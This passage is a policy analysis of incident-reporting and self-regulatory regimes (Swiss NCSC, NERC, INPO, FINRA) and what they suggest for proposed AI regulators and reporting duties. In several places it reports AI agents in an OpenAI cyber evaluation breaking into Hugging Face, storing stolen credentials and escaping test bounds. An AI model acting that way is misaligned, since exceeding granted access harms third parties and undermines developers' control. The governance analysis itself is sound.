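The number of reports hardly changed when the fines became available. The Swiss NCSC's *Six-month reporting obligation for cyberattacks on critical infrastructures* (2025) counted 164 in the first six months and said that operators had reported on time. *Switzerland battles cyber attacks constantly*, a radio news item, put the total at 264 after ten months. Swissinfo's *Almost one attack a day reported on critical Swiss infrastructures* (2026) reports that the government gave a figure of 325 in late March 2026. Swissinfo attributes that figure to "last year",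 but the ten-month count suggests that the figure covers roughly the duty's first twelve months. If so, operators sent 164 reports before fines were possible and 161 in the following six months.

These figures could mean that most operators complied from the start, so the fines had little to change, or that the operators that hid attacks kept hiding them. About a quarter of the reports came from public administration, followed by IT and telecommunications companies and then by banks and insurers. Around one in five concerned hacking, and 16% attempts to overwhelm a website or service with traffic.

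A comparison with the voluntary years would be more useful, but the published totals cover different kinds of reports. The NCSC received about 63,000 voluntary reports in 2024, mostly from members of the public and often about attempted fraud, while the 325 compulsory reports cover only attacks on critical infrastructure. The lower compulsory total is therefore not evidence that the duty discouraged reporting, and the voluntary total does not show how often a Swiss bank or hospital used to report an attack.

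### How the three transitions compare

| | United States | Australia | Switzerland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | CERT/CC, at a university, 1988 | AusCERT, at three universities, 1993 | MELANI, a partnership run by government, 2004 |
| Government's own team | US-CERT, 2003; part of CISA from 2018 | CERT Australia, 2010 | MELANI; part of the NCSC from 2020 |
| What prompted compulsion | SolarWinds and Colonial Pipeline | Threats to infrastructure; then the Optus and Medibank thefts | The growing threat of cyberattacks |
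| Incident-reporting duty | Passed in 2022, not yet in force | In force from 2022 | In force from April 2025 |
| Original body today | Still at Carnegie Mellon | Still at the University of Queensland | Absorbed into the NCSC |
| Voluntary work that continues | Research on flaws, voluntary reports, sector partnerships | AusCERT's warnings and help for members | Information exchange on the NCSC's platform |

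Most of the time it took to establish mandatory reporting passed before anyone had drafted a duty to report. Once legislators decided to act, Australia moved fastest. An amendment created the duty in December 2021, and reporting began about seven months later, in July 2022. Switzerland needed about a year and a half. In the United States, more than four and a half years have passed since the president signed CIRCIA. AI legislation could move faster than the early history suggests, since lawmakers can now copy a reporting system instead of inventing one.

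The early teams were created because of incidents that mainly worried people who ran computer networks. Support for compulsion grew in the United States and Australia after attacks that affected the general public by interrupting fuel supplies or exposing medical records. The Hugging Face breach mostly harmed another technology company. The intrusion into Australia's Medicare portal might matter more politically, even though its direct effects were minor.

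Separate funding and useful technical work helped CERT/CC and AusCERT survive, but neither received the new powers. MELANI disappeared as an organization because it already belonged to the government, which could reorganize it without asking its members. If governments followed this route for AI, the Frontier Model Forum would probably keep its exchange among developers while an agency collected the compulsory reports. The Forum's members might then use it to discuss how to avoid reporting, or to work out what an incident meant before the formal report was due.

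CISA has continued to expand its voluntary work with industry alongside its powers. In November 2026 it improved its form for voluntary company reports, and earlier that year it established ANCHOR-CI, a framework for cooperation between government and industry, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Expects Final CIRCIA Rule in September* (2026). CIRCIA protects voluntary reports in the same way as compulsory ones, so a company that is unsure whether it must report an event is still protected if it does.

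The US government's planned AI-ISAC would be the voluntary stage of this route for AI. According to Cybersecurity Dive, CISA official Nick Andersen said there was no timeline for it, and that the government wanted to get it right so that the industry would not feel a need for "a separate, parallel group". Companies have now proposed two such groups, SAFE and the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

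Congress could avoid CIRCIA's long delay. A law for developers of the most capable models would cover perhaps a few dozen companies, compared with 316,000 organizations under CIRCIA, so an agency would have far fewer exceptions and overlapping duties to settle. Congress could also skip much of the rulemaking by defining a reportable incident in the statute. California did this in SB 53, but its definition did not cover the Hugging Face breach.

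## The power grid: an industry council that gained binding powers

In the United States and Australia, new legal powers went to government agencies, while the original response teams stayed as they were. In the North American electricity industry, the new powers went to a body that power companies had founded, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC). For almost four decades it was a voluntary council that could not punish anyone. Since 2007 it has been able to fine a power company a million dollars a day or more for breaking its rules.

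NERC is now a supervised self-regulatory organization, meaning a private body that is funded by its industry, sets rules that legally bind that industry, and is controlled by a government agency. That agency is the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which also regulates wholesale electricity sales between states.

### Four decades of voluntary rules

Utilities link their networks so they can help one another when a line or power plant fails, but the links also let failures spread. On November 9, 1965, a protective device in Ontario disconnected a single power line, and within minutes about 30 million people in Canada and the northeastern United States had lost electricity. The utilities responded by setting up the National Electric Reliability Council (NERC) on June 1, 1968, with nine regional organizations under it, according to NERC's chronology of its standards. Members agreed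 to follow common operating procedures, but nobody could force them to comply.

After a blackout in New York City in July 1977, Congress let the federal government propose reliability standards, which would still have been voluntary. The government never used this authority.

Until the 1990s most utilities were local monopolies that could pass the cost of careful maintenance on to their customers. Then regulators opened wholesale electricity to competition, and a company that spent less on reliability could gain an advantage over its neighbors. Two large blackouts hit the western states in the summer of 1996. NERC came to favor legal backing for its rules, and by 1998 Congress was considering bills to provide it, but it did not pass one until 2005.

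On August 14, 2003, about 50 million people in eight states and Ontario lost power. ENR's *Reliability Standards Fail Test And Investigators Ask Why* reported that NERC's president, Michehl Gent, said at the time that "either somebody broke the rules" or NERC did not have the right ones. A joint American and Canadian investigation found that an Ohio utility, FirstEnergy, had let trees grow too close to its high-voltage lines. Its alarm software had failed without its operators noticing, so they did not warn neighboring systems in time. The investigators concluded that FirstEnergy had violated several NERC rules and that other rules were too vague to enforce. Their first recommendation was to make the standards mandatory, with penalties for breaking them.

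Penalties are likely to affect whether a utility cuts back trees, a routine expense that it can otherwise postpone for years without consequences. The threat of a fine would not have repaired the alarm software, though. One blackout also cannot show how often utilities had been ignoring the rules, and ENR considered that the voluntary system had worked reasonably well for 37 years.

### The 2005 act and NERC's certification

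The Energy Policy Act, which President George W. Bush signed on August 8, 2005, added section 215 to the Federal Power Act (U.S. Code, *Title 16—Conservation*). Under section 215, anyone could apply to become the country's single "electric reliability organization", and FERC would decide whether to certify the applicant. Congress did not name NERC in the law, whereas the Polish parliament later named NASK in its own.

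An applicant had to show that it could write and enforce adequate standards. Its own rules also had to meet several conditions:

- It had to be independent of the companies it would police, while giving them a fair say in choosing its directors.
- It had to divide its costs fairly among electricity users.
- It needed impartial procedures for imposing penalties, and had to let the public comment on proposed standards.
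- Once certified, it had to seek recognition in Canada and Mexico, since the grid crosses both borders and an American statute does not.

Congress gave FERC 180 days to write the detailed regulations. FERC issued *Rules Concerning Certification of the Electric Reliability Organization* (2006) on February 3, one day before the deadline. NERC applied in April, and FERC certified it on July 20. At the start of 2007, NERC replaced "Council" in its name with "Corporation". That March, FERC approved 83 of the 107 standards NERC had submitted, but asked for changes to 56 of those 83. The approved standards became enforceable on June 18.

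The whole process took 22 months, whereas CISA has spent more than four and a half years on its reporting rule. NERC had the advantage of an existing rulebook to submit, which engineers had been revising for decades. An AI body would lack that advantage. The Frontier Model Forum has an information-sharing agreement and some published guidance, but no comparable operating rules to convert into binding ones.

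The act also states that the certified organization is not a department or agency of the US government. NERC has authority over the high-voltage network but not local distribution, and it cannot order anyone to build a power plant or a transmission line.

### How a NERC standard binds a company

Section 215 requires "all users, owners and operators" of the high-voltage system to comply with approved standards. NERC and six regional bodies keep a register of these companies and the functions each performs, such as owning a power plant or operating transmission lines. A company can contest its listing, but it cannot resign as a member of an association could. Federal regulations also require every registered company to give FERC, NERC and its regional body the information they need to carry out Section 215.

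Anyone can propose a standard. A team of mostly industry specialists writes a draft, the public comments on it, and the industry votes. Approval requires a two-thirds majority, with votes weighted by sector so that no one type of company can dominate. NERC's board, whose members must be independent of the industry, then adopts the standard and sends it to FERC.

**Approval or return.** FERC can approve a standard it finds "just, reasonable, not unduly discriminatory or preferential, and in the public interest". It must give weight to NERC's technical expertise, but not to NERC's view of how a standard affects competition. That exception protects smaller companies from rules that favor the firms whose engineers wrote them. FERC cannot rewrite a standard it disapproves of and must return it to NERC.

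FERC can, however, order NERC to propose a standard on a particular subject. In April 2013, gunmen damaged transformers at a substation in Metcalf, California. The following March, FERC gave NERC 90 days to write a standard on physical security, and NERC met the deadline. The industry vote used to be able to block a standard that FERC had ordered. After FERC objected in 2010, NERC gave its board a way to submit an ordered standard even if the voters had rejected it.

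In *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, Thomas (2026) argues that FERC is too weak a model for AI. Thomas says the US securities regulator can add to or delete the rules of the bodies it supervises, while FERC can demand a proposal but cannot impose consequences for an inadequate one. The claim about consequences may go too far, because Section 215 lets FERC take "such action as is necessary or appropriate" against NERC to make it comply with an order. But FERC still cannot write the missing standard itself, so a reluctant industry can slow FERC down.

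The regional bodies do most of the compliance checking. About every three years, they audit the companies with the most responsibility for running the grid, and they audit others according to risk. Companies also report their own violations, partly because NERC considers self-reporting when it sets a penalty.

**Penalties and appeal.** Before penalizing a company, NERC or a regional body must notify it and offer a hearing. NERC then files the penalty and the record of the case with FERC. The company has 30 days to ask FERC for a review, and the penalty can take effect on the 31st day. Asking for a review does not suspend the penalty unless FERC so decides. FERC may confirm, change or cancel the penalty, and the company can challenge that decision in a federal appeals court.

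The Utilities Technology Council (2021) put the maximum fine at $1 million per violation per day, counted back to the date when the standard took effect. That original ceiling rises with inflation and had passed $1.5 million by 2024. Actual penalties are usually far smaller, because the act requires them to be reasonably related to the seriousness of the violation and to take account of efforts to fix it. In one of the largest cases, in 2019, a utility that NERC did not name agreed to pay $10 million for 127 violations of security standards. California's SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation, however long it lasts, so a month-long violation could in theory cost a utility about 45 times as much as an AI developer.

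NERC's sanctions can also include limits on a company's activities or operations. FERC can act without waiting for NERC and can order compliance when a company "is about to engage" in a violation, but it must first give notice and an opportunity for a hearing. A similar power over AI developers would have needed an emergency procedure to keep OpenAI from resuming its cyber evaluations on July 7, 2026.

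### What utilities must report to the E-ISAC

NERC also runs the Electricity Information Sharing and Analysis Center (E-ISAC), which dates from 1999. Much of the reporting it receives is voluntary. The E-ISAC (2026) asks members to report things such as drones near their facilities, cut wires, gunfire damage and threats against staff. But a binding NERC standard requires that certain cyber incidents be reported to the E-ISAC.

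The original reporting requirement covered an incident only if it had compromised or disrupted a task needed to keep the grid reliable, and utilities reported no such incidents in 2015 or 2016. In December 2017 FERC wrote that the absence of reports "suggests a gap" in the rules. Other agencies had counted more incidents. Sobczak (2018), in *Grid monitor gambles on more utility information-sharing*, found that the Energy Department had recorded eight cyber incidents on the grid since 2015, while the Department of Homeland Security, which promised to anonymize what companies told it, counted dozens in the energy sector every year. Because the agencies used different definitions, these figures do not show that utilities were breaking NERC's rule, but they do show how little it required.

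In July 2018, FERC ordered NERC to write a broader reporting standard that also covered attempts that could help someone harm the grid later (FERC, 2018). FERC approved the result, CIP-008-6, in June 2019, and it took effect in January 2021, three years after the proposal. A guide from ReliabilityFirst, one of the regional bodies, gives the reporting deadlines (*Incident Response and Incident Management*, 2020).

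| What has happened | Deadline |
|---|---|
| An attacker has compromised or disrupted a system that performs a reliability task, the electronic barrier around it, or the equipment that controls or monitors access | 1 hour |
| Someone has tried to compromise a protected system and failed | End of the next calendar day |
| The company has new information about an earlier report | 7 calendar days |

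The deadlines start when the company determines that an event belongs in one of these categories. US companies must send the same reports to the federal government's cybersecurity center, now part of CISA.

The rule in the second row legally requires companies to report some near misses, a requirement the Frontier Model Forum opposes for AI. An equivalent rule for AI developers would have required OpenAI to report its near miss of May 8, 2026, by the day after staff recognized it as an attempt. But McDonald Hopkins' *Federal Energy Regulatory Commission expands cybersecurity incident reporting requirements* notes that companies have some discretion over what counts as an attempt. This spares the E-ISAC a large volume of reports about routine network scans, but it also lets a company set a high threshold for reporting.

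NERC's definition of an incident suits AI agents better than CIRCIA's. Its *CIP-008-6* (2018), a late draft of the standard, covers "a malicious act or suspicious event". A company could not easily argue that its own agent's behavior was not a "suspicious event" merely because nobody intended harm.

### The wall between the E-ISAC and enforcement

NERC both helps utilities and punishes them, two roles that NIS2 separates. The staff who ask utilities to describe their weaknesses work for the organization that can fine the utilities for those weaknesses.

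NERC tries to solve this with internal barriers. Its code of conduct forbids E-ISAC staff to pass on information about possible violations, and forbids compliance staff to seek it from them. The two groups have separate computer networks, and doors with badge locks keep them apart. According to the security consultant Tom Alrich, quoted in Utility Dive, NERC "built a literal wall" through its Washington office.

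Many utilities' lawyers remained unconvinced. In June 2023 the Cyberspace Solarium Commission 2.0, a private successor to an advisory body that Congress had created, reported that in-house lawyers sometimes advised electricity companies to withhold information from the E-ISAC. The lawyers feared legal liability, including enforcement action. NERC replied that the separation had worked "effectively and without fail", and Alrich thought the concerns were overblown.

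Sobczak had found similar doubts five years earlier. Michael Fish, a security director at the Arizona utility Salt River Project, had no trust issues himself but expected others to feel more comfortable sharing once they understood the separation. Patrick Miller, a consultant, said that "what's volunteered is very little". At the time the E-ISAC had a budget of $21.9 million and planned to more than double its staff, but Miller thought this would not be enough to build trust.

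Neither Utility Dive nor Sobczak describes a case in which information given to the E-ISAC led to a penalty. The fear may be mistaken, but it can still affect what companies share. A lawyer who advises silence spares the client a small risk, while the harm falls mainly on other utilities that never get the warning. The evidence comes from interviews and expert opinion, and neither account includes a measurement of how much information the E-ISAC loses this way.

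NERC has tried to win utilities' trust through a program, described by HSToday, that brings their analysts into the E-ISAC to exchange knowledge and see how it protects what members share. The E-ISAC does pass some of what it learns across the barrier to the people at NERC who develop standards, and RTO Insider's *NERC Clarifies Information Sharing, APBs in Compliance Filing* reports that NERC had to reassure FERC that this did not breach companies' confidentiality. A utility might reasonably welcome a standard based on real attacks but dislike the idea that its own report could lead to a new obligation.

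Miller proposed moving the E-ISAC out of NERC and modeling it on NASA's aviation reporting system. Ron Fabela, of the security company Xona Systems, suggested that CISA could run it, but warned that federal agencies lag behind the private sector in this work. The Solarium group saw no obvious solution and concluded that the E-ISAC would probably lose important funding and relationships if it were separated from NERC.

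An AI body with new powers would face the same choice. If the Frontier Model Forum gained the power to fine its members, it could keep its existing information exchange separate from enforcement. That might be difficult at first, because its few staff would know one another and the few member companies.

### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

American nuclear plants have an industry body with considerable influence and no statutory power. The accident at the Three Mile Island reactor in Pennsylvania on March 28, 1979, happened partly because information was not shared. Eighteen months earlier, the same type of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators had made the same mistake of cutting back the emergency cooling water. That reactor was running at low power and suffered no serious damage. An engineer at the company that designed both reactors urged the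 company to warn other plants, but the warning did not reach Three Mile Island's operators.

The owners of US nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, and every company that runs a commercial reactor in the country belongs to it. INPO collects reports of equipment failures, mistakes and near misses, picks out those with wider lessons and recommends changes to all plants. Its inspection teams, which include staff from other utilities, visit each plant about every two years to check whether it has followed the recommendations. INPO keeps the resulting grades confidential but shares them at an annual meeting of the industry's chief executives, so they know whose plant has the lowest grade.

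INPO cannot fine a company or close a reactor. Its influence comes from three groups with more power than it has:

- The owners fear that another accident anywhere would turn the public against all of them, as Three Mile Island did.
- The industry's mutual insurer requires INPO membership and considers a plant's grade when setting premiums, so a bad inspection costs money.
- The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can shut down a plant. It relies on INPO for some work, such as accrediting training programs, and would presumably take on more itself if INPO failed.

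The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows how these pressures combine. INPO had criticized its management for years with little effect. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after finding that control room operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the owner's board that the company's recovery plan was inadequate and that senior management was at fault. The chief executive soon retired. INPO had given much the same warnings before, but now the plant was losing money every day and could not reopen without the NRC's consent.

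INPO has probably had more success than NERC in getting companies to describe embarrassing failures, since it has no enforcement staff to keep separate from the people who receive the reports. Outsiders can't easily verify this because INPO keeps its grades confidential. Nuclear plants became much more reliable after 1979, but the NRC also tightened its rules in those years, and nobody can cleanly separate the two effects.

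### How well the precedents fit AI

Utilities on a shared grid have a direct interest in one another's competence. In 2003, tree branches in Ohio helped cause a blackout in New York. AI developers are not connected in this way, and Anthropic's and Google's models kept working when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Their common interest is closer to that of nuclear plant owners, because a disaster caused by one company could bring restrictions on all of them. But it is weaker, because a developer may gain customers from a rival's scandal, whereas a utility in Georgia could not take over Three Mile Island's customers.

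NERC's engineers can also measure much of what they regulate. The grid has to stay close to 60 cycles per second, lines have temperature and voltage limits, and an inspector can measure the distance between a tree branch and a power line. Utilities may argue about where to set a limit but rarely about what it means. AI developers, by contrast, have no agreed measure of whether a model is safe enough to test or release. When OpenAI's staff advised on June 27, 2026 that the test run could continue, an auditor would have struggled to identify which rule they broke.

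This difficulty affects operating standards more than incident reporting. A body can check whether a developer reported unauthorized access within an hour without first deciding how to measure a model's safety. NERC's powers to set reporting deadlines, require information and penalize failures to comply with either would therefore transfer most easily.

The number of companies also matters. NERC's register lists well over a thousand, and most sell electricity in different places. No single utility can control a vote or threaten the organization by refusing to cooperate. The Frontier Model Forum has six members. Three of them could block any standard under a two-thirds rule, and each would be voting on requirements for its closest competitors. Drafting standards would also be harder, because most people who understand how these models are trained work for a few of the companies the standards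 would bind.

Anonymity is also easier to protect in a large industry. The E-ISAC can tell hundreds of utilities that one of them found a certain kind of malware in a control room, and few will guess which one. If an AI sharing center reported that agents in a cyber evaluation had taken over a package store, the other developers could probably identify the company by ruling out themselves and a few rivals.

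An AI version of INPO would avoid the disputes over legal authority, but it would lack the backing that INPO gets from the NRC. For *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (2025), Mitch, Malone and colleagues studied seven US security regimes in industries including nuclear power, chemicals and health care. They compared three possible compliance regimes for AI and judged that an industry-led certification scheme would give developers the weakest incentives to take part. They expected its standards to be more lenient, to avoid scaring companies away, though they thought developers might follow rules more sincerely if they had helped to write them. These are judgments about schemes that do not yet exist, but INPO's history supports them, since its criticism of Peach Bottom achieved little until the NRC closed the plant.

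No insurer has comparable influence over AI developers, and no US agency has the NRC's settled authority to stop a dangerous operation. The government has intervened in other ways. Thomas recounts that the Commerce Department used export controls in 2026 to make Anthropic disable its Fable 5 model, and that the White House put similar pressure on OpenAI, before informal negotiations ended both restrictions. A developer that fears such intervention might listen to an industry body, but it would have a much less clear idea of what the government could do to it than nuclear plant owners had of what the NRC could do to them. It also could not know which failures would prompt intervention or whether following the body's advice would prevent it.

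## Proposals to give an AI industry body binding powers, and the constitutional objections

Eastland and Cook report in *US considers creating Finra-like watchdog to vet advanced AI models* that by July 2026, AI executives were complaining about the improvised way the US government had held back their models. Several proposals would replace this improvised pressure with a supervised self-regulatory organization like NERC. Most were modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American brokerage firms.

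### How FINRA works

In 1934 Congress let stock exchanges keep policing their own members but gave the new Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) power to step in. A 1938 law extended the arrangement to brokers who traded outside the exchanges. William O. Douglas, an early SEC chairman, wanted the government to keep a shotgun "behind the door, loaded, well oiled, cleaned, ready for use" and hoped it would never have to fire. The private bodies left gaps, and in 1975 Congress gave the SEC more power to review their decisions, change their rules and enforce the law itself. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, calls this shift the "federalization" of self-regulation.

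*AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026) describes how FINRA works now. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms and a $1.3 billion budget, which is funded by industry fees and almost as large as the SEC's. It writes rules on subjects from record-keeping to fraud. A minor rule change takes effect as soon as FINRA publishes it, and the SEC has 60 days to reverse it. A major change first needs public comment and SEC approval, which often takes a few months.

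FINRA also inspects its members and can fine them, suspend them or bar them from the business. A firm can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court.

FINRA's powers over information would be the most useful to an incident body. Member firms have 30 days to report certain events, such as a customer's written complaint of theft or forgery. FINRA's staff can also demand documents and testimony from a firm and its employees, and a refusal can end a career in the industry. But FINRA cannot subpoena outsiders. An AI body with the same powers could have demanded OpenAI's logs after the Hugging Face breach, but not records from the company whose service the agents had used to store stolen credentials, unless that company was also a member.

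### The plans put forward in 2026

In April, Thomas proposed that Congress turn the Frontier Model Forum into an AI version of FINRA. Congress would create a supervising agency and require every developer above a threshold to join the Forum. The agency would recognize the Forum as the industry's self-regulatory organization, and the Forum would write rules subject to the agency's final say. For example, if a new model scored above a set level on a test of biological risk, the developer would have to run further tests before releasing it. If the developer released it without them, the Forum could suspend the model and impose a fine.

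Thomas regards the Forum as already close to a body with binding powers, lacking only statutory authority, compulsory membership and government oversight. That probably understates the change, because the Forum's staff, who run an information exchange and write guidance, would have to start inspecting and punishing the companies that pay them.

Google adopted the idea in June in *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026), which proposes a "frontier AI regulatory organization", or FARO. At first, outside auditors would check each year whether a developer had followed its own published safety framework, and would send their findings to the FARO in confidence. Audits of the models themselves would come later, once the FARO had adopted technical standards. Google compares the FARO to bodies that enforce binding rules, but Walker (2026), in *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach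 to AI governance*, introduced it as a way to verify "independent, voluntary audits". Voluntary audits could suit the early years, but Google sets no date for making them compulsory.

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published on July 14, Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis proposed a new standards body that would be explicitly voluntary at first. Developers would give it access to their models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved "effective and robust", a model would have to pass them before its developer could offer it in the United States. The body might also coordinate a slowdown in development. Fortune (2026) considered the voluntary start politically astute because the Trump administration had repeatedly rejected a licensing system. Hassabis does not say who would decide whether the tests were good enough to be required by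 law.

Three days later, as Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy of the Council on Foreign Relations recount, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop it. Eastland and Cook wrote that the new regulator would report to the SEC, and that both AI companies and Wall Street firms worried about cyberattacks would have a larger role in setting safety standards.

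| | Frontier Model Forum, recognized by statute | FARO | Hassabis's standards body | Treasury-backed regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Act of Congress | Left open | Voluntary, then a condition of release in the US | Still under discussion in July |
| Supervisor | A new agency, or an enlarged federal AI center | Commerce, Treasury or Energy Department | Federal, but no agency named | SEC |
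| Rulemaking | The Forum drafts and the supervisor approves | The FARO, working with federal experts | The body designs tests with agencies and national laboratories | AI and financial firms take part |
| Enforcement | Fines, suspension of models, exclusion from the market | Audits first; sanctions not specified | A model that fails cannot be released | Not public |
| Incident information | No reporting rule among the examples | Named as an aim, without a trigger or deadline | Cooperation on serious flaws found after release | None reported |

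In April, Thomas wanted the supervisor to be a new agency, but by July preferred to build one around the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing center, because it already had the technical staff. The SEC has decades of experience supervising private regulators, but Thomas argues that it lacks the expertise and security arrangements to judge whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon.

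Thomas would also let the AI supervisor request a rule by a deadline and impose its own if the industry's response was inadequate, a power that FERC lacks. Developers would then have a reason to write a serious rule, since the supervisor could otherwise write one for them.

### The small place given to incidents

These plans are mainly designed to stop the release of dangerous models, and contain much less about collecting incident reports. A review 30 days before release, for example, would not have covered the research model involved in the Hugging Face breach, because OpenAI never meant to release it.

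Thomas's July design comes closer. It would require safety evaluations even for models that only the developer's staff use, and inspectors would audit models throughout their life cycle. Each developer would also appoint safety officers, who could report emerging risks directly to the self-regulatory organization's board. An officer at OpenAI might have done so in May, when agents in training first reached the internet. But reporting would have been the officer's choice, because Thomas proposes no duty to report specified kinds of events within a set time.

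A statute could add an incident-reporting requirement in a few sentences by telling the new body to write a reporting rule. The plan for the Standards Authority for Frontier AI is more explicit, since its standards would cover incident reporting, though only for companies that accept them.

### Designs that keep the power in government hands

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants a federal agency like the one that regulates aviation. According to Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026), the agency could block model releases from its first day. This avoids the difficulty of giving public power to a private body, and companies would have no voluntary period to prolong. The government would have to hire the experts, though, and Thomas estimates that a good AI engineer earns roughly $1 million a year. Congress could let an agency pay that much and exempt it from the usual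 slow procedures, but Thomas argues that it never does, whereas it has repeatedly created self-regulatory organizations with those advantages.

The FRONTIER Act, a House bill by Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, is the federal proposal with the clearest link to incident reporting. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), citing Politico, reports that Trahan was rewriting the bill in November. The new version would expand the reporting of safety incidents and add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors. It would override only state laws that are less strict. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead alone.

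Other proposals would have licensed private evaluators do the checking. Under California's SB 813, still pending when Thomas wrote in April, a state commission would license independent organizations to verify AI companies' safety, and a company that passed could gain some protection from lawsuits. The evaluators would not be the developer's competitors, which removes one objection to an industry body. But participation is voluntary, so a developer that wanted to hide safety problems could avoid inspection by giving up the protection.

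The Cato Institute would divide the work by subject. A private evaluation body for cybersecurity might answer to CISA, and another for biological risks to the health department. Each agency would know its field better than a general AI regulator could. The division might be awkward for incident reporting, however. The Hugging Face breach was both a cyberattack and a failure to control an AI agent, and in early July nobody outside OpenAI could have known which body should receive the report. A shared reporting office would solve that problem, but it would be an exception to the division by subject.

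### Where the plans stood in early December 2026

Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reported that Hassabis hoped to have the standards body running before the end of the year. But the draft executive order calling for a self-regulatory organization stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. The delay left the developers' private Standards Authority as the only such body still planned for an early launch.

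In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball described the pledge that six companies signed with Trump on September 29 as a stopgap in place of federal legislation, which Trump continued to oppose. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the document acknowledges it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into law.

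Congress may now be more willing than the president. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November and take control in January, with 56 of the 100 Senate seats. The FRONTIER Act will lapse when the current Congress ends, so Trahan will have to reintroduce it. It would normally need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, and a two-thirds majority in both chambers if Trump vetoed it. Democrats have neither on their own.

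### What the government could do without a new statute

Thomas believes that only legislation can make membership compulsory and the rules binding, but suggests two steps that the president could take first.

One proposal uses the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president sponsor voluntary agreements among competitors for national defense. Companies that act within such an agreement have a defense against antitrust claims. The act requires the government to find a threat to national defense or preparedness, the attorney general to conclude that no option less harmful to competition would work, and officials to attend the meetings. In 2020 the government used this power to let companies coordinate supplies of medical equipment during the COVID-19 pandemic.

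Thomas would use it to set up an early version of the self-regulatory organization, which would write testing guidelines and submit them to CAISI for approval. The antitrust defense alone would help an incident-sharing body, because developers could discuss in detail how an agent had escaped, and perhaps agree to suspend a dangerous kind of test, with less fear that a court would treat the agreement as collusion. But no developer would have to join the body or answer its questions.

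In 2023 President Joe Biden used another part of the same act to require developers of the largest models to report their safety test results to the government. His order, which Trump revoked in January 2025, gave the power to demand information only to the government, not to an industry body.

Thomas's other proposal is to make compliance with CAISI-approved standards, which could include a reporting duty, a condition of selling AI to federal agencies. This would give the government much more leverage over companies that want defense contracts than over those that sell mainly to consumers. A contractor that broke the rule would risk losing business, but officials might hesitate to cut off a model their own agencies depended on.

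A third possibility is for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, to hold companies to what they have promised in public. The September pledge, which the White House called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, is the obvious candidate. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to:

- monitor their models' abilities and behavior, and make sure that the models do not break into other systems;
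- give an internal team the job of checking that these controls work;
- hire an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- have an independent committee of the board oversee the whole arrangement.

The Cato Institute suggests that making these promises public could let the FTC punish a company that breaks them. Mondaq's *The FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement Concerning The Suppression Of Accuracy* (2026) explains that the agency treats a statement as deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably and matters to that consumer's decision. An AI company could argue that hardly anyone chooses a chatbot because of a board committee. A claim to have "robust" controls is also hard to disprove.

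The promises became more precise on December 3, when officials met the signatories. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by December 31, and to "aim" to have the board committee meet by January 31, 2027. An investigator could easily establish whether a company had hired an auditor by the deadline, but would find it harder to show a broken promise if the committee met late, because the companies agreed only to aim for that date.

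Even so, FTC enforcement would be a poor substitute for a statute. The agency usually cannot fine a company for a first deception. It has to obtain an order first, and violating that order can lead to a fine. It also could not accuse a developer that never signed the commitments of breaking them, and signatories that fear enforcement can promise less next time. Duball noted that at the September meeting Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that would deal with misuse, but not the FTC. The four commitments also give no outside body a right to be told about incidents, so a developer could comply fully without reporting any.

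### The constitutional argument against a private regulator

If Congress did pass a statute, someone would almost certainly challenge it in court. American courts apply what lawyers call the private nondelegation doctrine, which limits the public power that Congress can hand to a private body. Applied to an AI version of FINRA, the argument has three premises:

1. Forcing a competitor to obey a rule is an exercise of government power.
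2. A private body may exercise government power only under the government's control.
3. The government would not have enough control over the proposed body.

If all three are true, the arrangement is unconstitutional, however useful it might be.

In *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936), the Supreme Court considered a law that let the producers of more than two-thirds of a district's coal, together with representatives of most of its miners, set minimum wages that also bound the remaining producers. The Court called this "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form", partly because the rule makers were private and partly because their interests could conflict with those of the companies they bound. A few large AI developers writing rules for a smaller rival would raise both concerns.

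Congress then rewrote the coal law. Under the new version, boards of producers proposed minimum prices, and a government commission could approve, reject or change them. In *Sunshine Anthracite Coal Co. v. Adkins* (1940), the Court upheld this because the producers worked under the commission's authority. Supporters of an AI body can therefore accept the first two premises and still win if they can show that the government has enough control over the body.

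Recent horse-racing cases show that judges disagree about how much control a federal agency must have over a private body with binding powers. In 2020 Congress created the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, a private body that writes and enforces safety and anti-doping rules under FTC oversight. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held in 2022 that the FTC's role was too weak because it could not change the Authority's rules. Congress gave it that power within weeks, and two other appeals courts then accepted the amended law. In 2024 the Fifth Circuit accepted the rulemaking but rejected the enforcement, because the Authority still decided whom to investigate and penalize. In June 2025 the Supreme Court told all three courts to reconsider.

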